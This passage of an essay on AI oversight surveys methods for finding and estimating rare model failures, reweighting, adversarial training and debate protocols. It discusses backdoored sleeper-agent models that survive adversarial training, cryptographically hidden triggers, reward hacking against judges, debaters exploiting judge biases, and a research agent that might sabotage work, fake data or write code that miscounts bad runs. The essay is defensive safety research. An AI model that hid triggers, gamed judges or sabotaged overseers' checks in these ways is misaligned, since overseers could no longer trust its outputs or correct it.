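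A likely reason is that these networks can fit all of their training data. A small model has to make errors somewhere, and the example weights determine where, but a network that gets every example right has no such trade-off. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameters, restored some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), also found that the effect fades, and that L2 regularization restored it only when the two classes were equally common in the training data.

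Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this result in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. ERM, or empirical risk minimization, is ordinary training on the average error. They consider linear models with more parameters than training examples. Each training step changes the parameters by a weighted sum of the training inputs. If these inputs are linearly independent, training can reach only one set of parameters that fits all the examples, so every weighting that reaches zero training error ends at the same model.

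Zhai and colleagues trained a linear model with 784 parameters on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. The model converged to the same parameters whether they trained it normally, gave the examples fixed weights, or changed those weights during training. They also prove that ordinary and reweighted training produce nearly the same model when a neural network is very wide. Regularization helps only if it is strong enough to noticeably reduce accuracy on the training data. Real networks are not as wide as the theorem requires, and developers often stop training long before convergence.

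### Protecting the worst group

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) trains a model to minimize its error on the worst distribution in a chosen set, instead of on the training distribution D. In group DRO, the set consists of all mixtures of a few known groups of examples. Training increases the weight on groups with high error.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested group DRO on three datasets with misleading patterns. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so a network can do well by looking at the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, the task is to tell whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such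 as "never" usually signal a contradiction.

The table shows accuracy on the worst group of test examples, first when the networks fitted nearly all of the training data, and then when Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early.

| Dataset | Ordinary, full training | Group DRO, full training | Ordinary, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
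| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With full training, group DRO made no difference on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI. The networks were already right on at least 99% of the training examples in every group, so few failures were left to reweight. The networks' errors occurred on new examples. With early stopping, group DRO improved the worst group's accuracy by 12 to 79 percentage points over ordinary training, and reduced average accuracy by only 1 to 3 points.

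This is good evidence that reweighting can protect a small group if developers prevent the network from fitting every training example. But Sagawa and colleagues knew which groups to protect, and their main experiments had only four or six. An accuracy of 88.3% on the worst of four groups is an average over that group, so the network could still get a particular blond man wrong every time.

### Adaptive weights in language-model training

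When nobody knows the groups in advance, a training procedure can form them from the model's failures. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 14,000 mathematics problems. They continually sorted the problems into groups by how often at least one of eight attempts succeeded, and gave exponentially more weight to groups with a higher recent loss, up to a cap.

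On mathematics and science benchmarks, the share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts rose from 50.7% to 55.7% for the smallest model, from 56.3% to 63.7% for the middle one, and from 62.0% to 67.6% for the largest. These figures may be slightly high because they come from the best checkpoint of each run. In a separate test on MATH, accuracy on the worst group was 33.9% with ordinary training and 39.6% with the new method. An earlier form of group DRO reached 37.7%, but it concentrated its weight on about 12 groups, compared with about 24 for the new method.

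The gains are useful, but the models still failed on about 60% of attempts in the worst group. Late in training, most of the extra weight also went to problems the model already solved fairly often, with at least one success in 60–90% of its sets of eight attempts.

Reweighting has trouble with the most persistent failures partly because of how the training algorithm works. For each problem, the model makes four attempts, and the algorithm compares the reward for each attempt with the average of the four. The weight multiplies these differences. If all four attempts fail, the differences are zero, so the weight has no effect. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts at a problem fails all four about 96% of the time, so it rarely learns anything from that problem. A model that lies about a question in every attempt would likewise learn nothing from it, even if the judge caught every lie.

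Panaganti and colleagues also tested a method that keeps the weights unchanged and gives difficult problems more attempts, with the average held at four per problem. It improved benchmark results by about as much as reweighting did. Extra attempts give the model more chances to produce a right answer that training can reinforce, but they can't help if it never produces one.

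## Can the failing inputs be found in the first place?

Reweighting can correct a rare failure only after someone has found it. If a failure has probability p, then n random samples all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when n is about 3/p. An overseer who wants a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure therefore needs about three million samples. If a search makes the failure 1,000 times more likely, about 3,000 samples are enough.

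If the search finds no failures in 3,000 samples, the overseer can be 95% confident that the failure's rate is below one in a million, but only if the search makes this failure 1,000 times likelier. The overseer can measure that factor for known failures, but it may be much lower, or even zero, for an unknown one.

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) proves in a formal model that when there are many possible situations and few samples, the samples don't adequately cover rare situations with high losses. It concludes that overseers should concentrate on safety-critical cases instead of covering everything evenly. This helps only if they can recognise those cases in advance.

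### Rare questions and rare answers

A model may always lie in reply to a few rare questions, or it may lie in a small share of its answers to an ordinary question. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured the second kind of rarity in responses to 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of them.

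If a model lies at random in a small fraction of its answers to a question, a majority vote over a few answers removes most of the lies. Such lies matter mainly when a model acts billions of times without anyone comparing its outputs. Voting can't remove a lie that the model always tells in reply to a rare question, so an overseer has to find that question.

### Turning a biased search into an estimate

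A search that favours failures exaggerates how common they are. Importance sampling corrects for this. If the overseer draws inputs from a distribution Q instead of the training distribution D, then

Pr[failure under D] = average over x from Q of (D(x)/Q(x)) × (1 if the model fails on x, otherwise 0).

Suppose D is uniform over a billion questions and the model fails on 1,000 of them, all within one topic of a million questions. If the overseer samples only from that topic, each of its questions is 1,000 times more likely to be drawn than under D, so each failure gets a weight of 1/1,000. About 100 of every 100,000 samples will be failures. The estimated failure rate on D is then 100/100,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, which matches the true rate. Random sampling from D would take about 100 million samples to find as many failures.

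Suppose the model also fails on 9,000 questions outside the topic. The true failure rate is ten in a million, but the estimate is still one in a million, and more samples only make the overseer more confident in the wrong estimate. The formula requires Q to give nonzero probability to every input on which the model can fail.

Giving the other failing inputs a tiny probability satisfies the requirement but may not help in practice. If the overseer draws 1% of the samples from D and the rest from the topic, the estimate is correct on average. But an overseer who runs the procedure once has a 99% chance of missing the other failures in all 100,000 samples and getting a reassuring estimate near one in a million, which is ten times too low. In the remaining 1% of cases, a single failure with a weight of about 100 raises the estimate to roughly 1,000 in a million.

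Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to the answers to a fixed question. They sample from a modified, less safe version of the model, and can mix in the original model so that every possible answer has a nonzero probability. Their estimates match those from brute-force sampling but need 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They also found that ordinary rewording can change a question's risk by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the risk of another.

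Much rarer events can be found in small models. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train a copy of a model to produce the event more often, while limiting how far the copy departs from the original. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For the events they could verify best, which were rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as random sampling, counting the compute used to train the copy.

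After that training, with 128 samples per estimate, about 95% of estimates on the smaller model were within 1.2 orders of magnitude (a factor of 16) of the true probability. That is accurate enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million. But Yang and colleagues chose events for which they could calculate reliable reference probabilities, and nobody has such a reference for an unknown lie.

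### Training against a search

Adversarial training searches for inputs on which a model fails and adds them to the training data. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) tested how reliable this could make a model on a simple task. A language model continued short stories, and a second model, the classifier, had to reject every continuation in which a character was injured. Contractors looked for injuries that the classifier missed, at first by hand and later with software that suggested wording changes. The researchers then retrained the classifier on the examples the contractors found.

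This training raised the average time contractors needed to find a new failure from 13 minutes to 26 with the software, and from 20 minutes to 44 without it. The classifier was harder to fool, but contractors could still fool it in under an hour on average. The researchers found more blatant failures than the contractors did, partly because they searched differently.

The training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. The test set contained 100,033 examples, of which 2,447 described injuries, and every version of the classifier missed two or three of those. The original version did this well because Ziegler and colleagues had set a very strict threshold, which also rejected about a quarter of the harmless examples. There were too few misses to detect even a halving of the failure rate. Detecting a halving would have taken around two million examples, each labeled by at least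 two people.

The time needed to find a failure is also an ambiguous measure, because it rises whether the classifier gets better at recognising injuries or merely learns to recognise the contractors' style of editing.

*Sleeper Agents* (2024) provides a clearer case of this problem. It trained a model to repeat a hostile phrase when the prompt contained a particular marker and to answer normally otherwise. After adversarial training, the model no longer reacted to the false triggers found during that training, but it still reacted to the real marker. A developer who did not know the marker would have seen the failures disappear and might have concluded that the model was safe.

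Later work suggests that planted behaviours are less robust than this experiment implied, though the results vary. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a replication with five versions of Llama models. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the behaviour from one. Fine-tuning on answers in the style of a pirate removed it completely or mostly from four, even though the training data didn't contain the trigger. But when the researchers trained a model to talk normally again, the behaviour came back, so the pirate training had apparently only suppressed it. The replication did not test adversarial training, so it is still unclear how general the 2024 result is.

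A search that finds one trigger may still miss others. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch et al., 2026) proves that training a model to respond to one trigger inevitably creates others that look different but cause the same behaviour, so removing the known trigger often leaves the behaviour intact. The paper recommends looking for the behaviour in the model's internal representations instead.

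A search can also find inputs related to a trigger without finding one that causes the failure. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applied its detection method to a reconstruction of the 2024 model. The highest-ranked results were phrases related to the hidden marker, but none of them caused the hostile output. An overseer who counted only observed failures would have missed this warning.

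In the worst case, finding the failing inputs is computationally infeasible, because an attacker can use cryptography to hide the trigger. "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" (2022) shows how to build such a backdoor.

### Forecasting from the largest risks

A developer can also estimate how likely the worst question is to produce bad behaviour without finding that question. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability that each test question produces a given bad behaviour. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the largest ones follow a regular pattern. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one question in n exceeds. Each time n grows tenfold, the logarithm of Q(n) shrinks towards zero by roughly the same factor.

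Suppose one question in 100 has a risk above 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has a risk above 10⁻⁶. The exponent shrinks from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. Multiplying it by 0.75 for each further step gives the forecasts in the last two rows.

| Number of questions | Exponent | Risk of the worst question, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 6 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 1 in 32,000 |
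| 100,000 | 3.4 | 1 in 2,400 |

Jones and colleagues fitted the trend to the ten largest risks in the test set. When they used 900 requests for instructions to make dangerous substances to forecast the highest risk among 90,000 such requests, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their tests of worst-question risk, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

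This method is useful for a developer who wants to know whether a risk will become serious as usage grows. It assumes that future questions come from the same distribution as the test questions, and that the trend seen in the test continues beyond it. A planted trigger would break the second assumption. If a model always lies in reply to one question in ten million and never otherwise, a test of 1,000 questions will almost certainly show no risk, so there will be no trend to extend. The method also forecasts the size of the greatest risk without identifying the question that produces it, so it provides no example to train on.

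### Estimating a failure rate from the inside

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives an example in which finding a failure is infeasible but estimating its probability is easy. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles any input into a string of 256 bits. If a model computed this function and one particular string counted as a failure, nobody could feasibly find an input that produces it. But the outputs look random, so anyone could estimate that string's probability at 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

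A similar method for language models splits the model's activations just before the output into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. Suppose a failure occurs only when both parts take unusual values, each of which occurs once in 10,000 inputs. The failure then has a probability of one in 100 million. A sample of 65,536 inputs would almost certainly not contain the failure, but it would contain each unusual value about six or seven times. Combining every first part with every second part gives 4.3 billion artificial samples, of which about 43 are failures, the same rate of one in 100 million.

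However, uncorrelated quantities are not always independent. If the two unusual values always occurred together, the true failure rate would be one in 10,000, and the estimate would be 10,000 times too low.

Wu and Hilton compared their methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. The task was to estimate how often a model would choose a particular next token when the true probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Importance sampling did best, followed by the method that recombines activations, and both beat random sampling.

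*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used the same models and found that these methods fail in different ways. For the rarest tokens, searches over inputs often found no trigger, so the estimated probability was zero. The recombination method tended to overestimate, which is the safer mistake if the event would be a catastrophe. The paper's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, nine steps with a 10% probability each give a probability of one in a billion. This method's estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered, and some were far too low because the assumed distribution of activations was wrong.

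A developer can also train the model to lower its estimated failure rate. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, because the estimate depends on the failures that the search found. An estimate based on activations lets the developer do this without a failing input. Latent adversarial training can also work when failing inputs are hard to find, because it perturbs the model's activations during training instead of searching for inputs.

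The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did their work, hopes to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe without an example of one. Its rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose someone wants to know what share of the numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors, and 520 of 1,000 random numbers do. Ordinary sampling gives an estimate of 52%. ARC would start by presuming that the share is half and that each number is independent of the others. The 1,000 results then correct the estimate only for those 1,000 numbers, so it stays at almost exactly 50%. If the presumption is wrong, the estimate may be far off, and someone has to find the structure that explains why.

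ARC's main success with neural networks so far is with untrained ones. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives an algorithm for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simple kind of network. The algorithm starts from the distribution of the inputs and calculates statistics of the activations layer by layer. The paper's theorem covers very wide networks with random weights, and guarantees accuracy only on average over those weights.

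A trained network's weights are far from random, and a dangerous model could be one of the exceptions. ARC therefore wants to detect structure as training creates it and use that structure to improve the estimates. Examining only the finished model may not be enough, because someone could have obfuscated its weights. ARC says its researchers do not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of using structure this way. They would also have to extend the method to real user questions, which they know only through examples. The approach is promising in principle, but nobody can yet apply it to a large language model.

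### Finding errors compared with correcting them

A self-corrector can remove an error's effect without finding the error. The table compares the bound on the linear corrector's chance of failing in a single trial, 2ε, with the number of random samples needed to find one error.

| Error rate | Samples for a 95% chance of finding an error | Chance that one correction fails, at most |
|---|---|---|
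| 1% | 300 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 0.2% |
| One in a million | 3 million | 0.0002% |

As errors get rarer, finding them takes more searching, but correction becomes more reliable. A program with a trillion possible inputs and an error rate of one in a million is still wrong on a million inputs, and someone has to find each one unless retraining generalises from the errors already found.

The two methods also need opposite kinds of query, since a good search has a high density ratio on the failing inputs and a self-corrector needs a low one on every input.

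When the error rate is too high for self-correction, errors are easy to find by random search. The linear corrector has no guarantee at an error rate of 25% or more, but at that rate 11 random questions give a 95% chance of finding an error. Developers could therefore use training to remove the common errors and self-correction to handle the rare ones.

That combination works only for questions with a random self-reduction. Searching for failing inputs doesn't require one, but someone has to recognise a wrong answer when the search produces it.

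## What could these techniques add to debate training?

Developers could use debate training to remove an AI's common errors and then apply the other techniques to the rare ones. Buhl and colleagues describe in detail what the training would have to achieve. They sketch a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, for an AI agent that does AI research for its developer. The agent works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, after which the developer resets the data centre. They focus mainly on the danger of sabotage, such as faked data.

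### Bounding the error rate

The argument has four parts. Training has to bring the debaters close to their best possible strategies. Those strategies have to give correct answers in all but a small fraction of cases. The developer then has to keep the agent's error rate below ε by continuing to train it during deployment. Finally, errors at a rate of ε must not be enough to cause a disaster. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can make this argument convincingly with current techniques, partly because a model might avoid the answers that training would reinforce.

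The last part limits the argument to low-stakes settings, where serious harm takes many bad actions. Suppose ε is 0.1%, the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, and sabotaging a paper takes ten bad actions. The agent then takes one bad action per run on average. If errors are independent, it takes ten or more in about one run in nine million. But an agent that takes ten bad actions in every tenth run and none in the others has the same error rate, and it sabotages 10% of its papers. Buhl and colleagues propose calculating the expected number of bad actions, but that number is the same in both cases, so the developer would also need evidence that errors don't cluster.

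As a further check, the developer would hold several debates on each finished paper and use it only if it passes every time. If a flawed paper has an independent 10% chance of passing each debate, it would pass three debates in a row 0.1% of the time. But more debates don't help if the flaw goes unnoticed because of a mistake that the judge always makes.

In a high-stakes setting, a single error could be disastrous, and retraining would come too late. Buhl and colleagues have two hopes for such settings, though they are far from confident in either. One is to generate many candidate actions and apply something like the continued training to them before the agent carries any out. This would lower the risk only if the developer has a good way to choose among the candidates, since one picked at random is still bad with probability ε. The other is that methods developed for training would also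 help in deployment. For example, a method for finding contexts where a model behaves badly might produce training data that closely resembles deployment.

### Averaging over many outputs

UK AISI's research agenda suggests averaging over many outputs rather than relying on any single one. This works well when the overseer needs an average anyway. Suppose someone wants to know what share of the functions in a large codebase have security flaws, and asks separate copies of a model to check 10,000 random functions. If the model's error rate on such functions is 0.1%, about ten answers will be wrong, so the estimated share will be off by about 0.1 percentage points. This is true even if an adversary chose which functions the model gets wrong.

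Averaging is much less useful if the overseer needs to know about one particular function. All the outputs then concern the same question, so averaging, like majority voting, works only if the model usually answers that question correctly and the answers are short enough to combine.

### Arguments too long to check

The safety case also needs a form of debate in which honesty is a winning strategy even when the debaters have limited computing power. The main obstacle is the obfuscated argument, which contains a false step that neither debater can find. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains one. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, so Bob knows that at least one of her claims is false. He would have to factor the number to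 find out which, and there is no publicly known efficient way to do that.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob doesn't have to find the error. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each one is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that subclaim. In the last round, a person judges a claim simple enough to check. Alice earns points by predicting the direction of Bob's errors.

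For example, suppose that exactly one of Alice's 100 subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a probability of 99%. If Alice says that this is too low for the one she picks, she gains 0.01 points if the subclaim is true and loses 0.99 if it is false. Her average gain is

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0,

so an error that she can't locate earns her nothing.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob always has a strategy of this kind that takes not much more computing power than Alice's. However, the bound on the strategy's size includes a factor of 8^q, where q is the number of subclaims per round, and this factor is about a billion when q is ten. The proof also shows only that the strategy exists, and constructing it by the proof's method would require already knowing the right answers.

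However, Bob can also defeat a true argument by slightly doubting many of its steps. The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments. An argument has stability parameter ρ if doubts of at most e about each subclaim can overturn the conclusion with probability at most ρe. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, overturning a quarter of those studies would remove the majority, so ρ is 4. A proof with 1,000 essential steps has a ρ of 1,000, so a doubt of just 0.1% about each step can be enough to defeat it.

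The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are true, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. Questions that have only unstable arguments therefore get no answer. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Barnes originally asked how to tell some honest arguments apart from obfuscated ones, but this protocol rejects both.

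It may also be hard to know whether an argument is stable. An earlier version of the paper made arguments stable by taking a majority over independent pieces of evidence. The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* stresses that this depends on the evidence being independent, which can't be verified within the debate. That version also had an error in its main theorem, which three of the authors corrected in July 2026.

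Under the corrected theorem, Alice answers fewer than 5ε of questions wrongly at equilibrium. The theorem assumes that she has a stable argument and that she knows the answer to every subclaim. Each assumption may fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, where d is the number of levels in the argument. With ε = 0.1%, ρ = 4 and d = 5, her error rate is below 0.5%, provided each assumption fails on no more than about one question in four million.

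Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that this is an average-case result, and they believe it has to be. So even if the method works, an overseer would still need a reduction to get a guarantee for each question.

Consistency checks would also be useful. Buhl and colleagues note that prover-estimator debate, unlike cross-examination, doesn't penalise a debater for inconsistency, such as changing the meaning of a term between subclaims. In the 2026 version, Alice has to supply the final pieces of evidence without seeing the rest of the debate. This keeps those pieces consistent with each other, but it doesn't do the same for the subclaims above them.

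### Mistakes that judges share

The result also depends on the people who judge the final claims. Random mistakes average out during training, but debaters can learn to exploit systematic ones. In *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving assumes that judges are wrong on at most a fraction ε of queries, but makes no assumption about which ones. Bob may overrule the judge on any queries he chooses, up to a fraction ε of the total. If he can change the outcome this way, the overseer treats the answer as uncertain.

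Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely queries and ε is 1%, so Bob can overrule ten judgements. If 70 of 100 judgements support Alice's conclusion and she needs a majority, she still wins with the 60 that remain after Bob overrules ten. If she needs all 100, Bob can always defeat her by overruling one.

Bob has to choose his set in advance, but it may be too large to write down. Irving therefore suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, and asking it about each query separately. The overseer can test Cliff on random queries to make sure it doesn't overrule the judge too often.

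The outcome depends heavily on which distribution the overseer uses to measure ε. If it is the distribution of questions people normally receive, Bob can overrule every judgement on a rare enough topic, and questions that depend on those judgements never get answered. If it is the distribution of queries that arise in debates, the overseer can observe it directly but still has to assume that people are rarely wrong on those queries.

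A commenter, Wei Dai, asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the right answers. Irving replied that teams with more time and expertise could check some of the judgements. A developer could also raise ε until it starts to interfere with useful work, then lower it a little. That shows how large an ε the developer can tolerate, but it doesn't measure how often judges are wrong.

### Experiments in 2026

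The best evidence that debate training can work comes from Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without debate, the model learned to exploit the judge, and its accuracy fell after peaking at 72.6%. When a second copy of the model criticised each solution, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed close to that level for much longer. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%.

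However, the critic needed a word limit. In early trials without one, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate. The trained model also still got a quarter of the problems wrong, far above the error rates that most self-correctors tolerate.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models in prover-estimator debate on questions about long texts, and neither role learned reliably. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's subclaims were often barely related to its main claim. Guan and Hou don't consider this a refutation of the method. Their models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the failure is weak evidence about whether larger models could learn it.

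Experiments on judges are more worrying for Irving's proposal. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged debates about unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, and panels with weighted voting reached 65.3%. The experiment was deliberately difficult, since about half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic, but an error rate of 35% is still far from a small ε. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though this may be due to chance. No panel method significantly improved the accuracy of AI judges.

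Some of these mistakes are probably systematic. In 196 of the trials analysed in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), one debater used an argument designed to exploit a bias. Judges sided with that debater in 62% of those trials.

### Does a piece of research code hide a flaw?

Suppose the agent in the data centre sends back code for testing whether a new AI model is safe, along with a log of 10,000 test runs. According to the code, the model behaved badly in 40 runs, or 0.4%, which is below the developer's limit of 1%. The overseer wants to know whether the code has a flaw that made it miss enough bad runs to put the true rate above 1%.

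The code first multiplies each run's measurements by a large fixed matrix to get a score. This step is linear, so the overseer can rerandomize it. If the measurements are whole numbers, the overseer can work modulo a large prime and apply the linear corrector. A wrong score is then extremely unlikely, provided the code is wrong on at most 1% of random inputs. If a trusted program is available, recalculating the scores with it would be simpler. Neither method shows whether the matrix is a sensible way to score the runs.

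Next, the code counts the bad runs. The overseer can check this step by adding a bad run to the log, which should raise the count by exactly one. To make a true rate above 1% look like 0.4%, the code has to ignore at least 60% of bad runs. If the overseer adds five bad runs that resemble the real ones, such code counts all five with a probability of at most 0.4⁵, or about 1%. The code might instead recognise the original log and give a false count only for that log. Adding a run would then make the count jump from 40 to its true value.

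The code also excludes some runs, supposedly because of equipment failures. The overseer may not have to judge whether that was reasonable. If the rate is still only 0.6% with those runs included, the exclusions don't affect the conclusion. If it is 3%, the conclusion depends on that judgement, and the overseer should treat it as uncertain.

Finally, the tests may not cover the dangerous behaviour. Nobody has a formula or an exact consistency check for this, so the overseer must rely on debate and its average error rate. Mixing in similar code with known flaws as decoys would give the error rate on this kind of code. It would also show whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting flaws, which *When does debate help a weak judge?* recommends checking before using debate to reward a model.

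| Question | Method | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Are the scores right? | Rerandomization | The scoring is linear, and the program is fixed, has no memory and is rarely wrong on random inputs |
| Is the count right? | Consistency checks | The added runs resemble real bad runs, and the code can't tell them apart |
| Do the exclusions matter? | Repeat the count without them | The log is genuine and still contains the excluded runs |
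| Do the tests cover the danger? | Debate with decoys | The decoys resemble this code, and judges rarely share a mistake that the debaters can exploit |

Suppose the debate misses 1% of such gaps in the tests. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of these methods fails is at most about 2%, and making the scores more reliable would barely lower that figure. The bound holds even if the failures are correlated, which is useful because, as *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* points out, existing oversight protocols have no satisfactory way to combine correlated evidence. But the bound assumes that the overseer hasn't overlooked another way the code could mislead. The debate's 1% is also an average over similar code, so the total is not a guarantee for this particular code.
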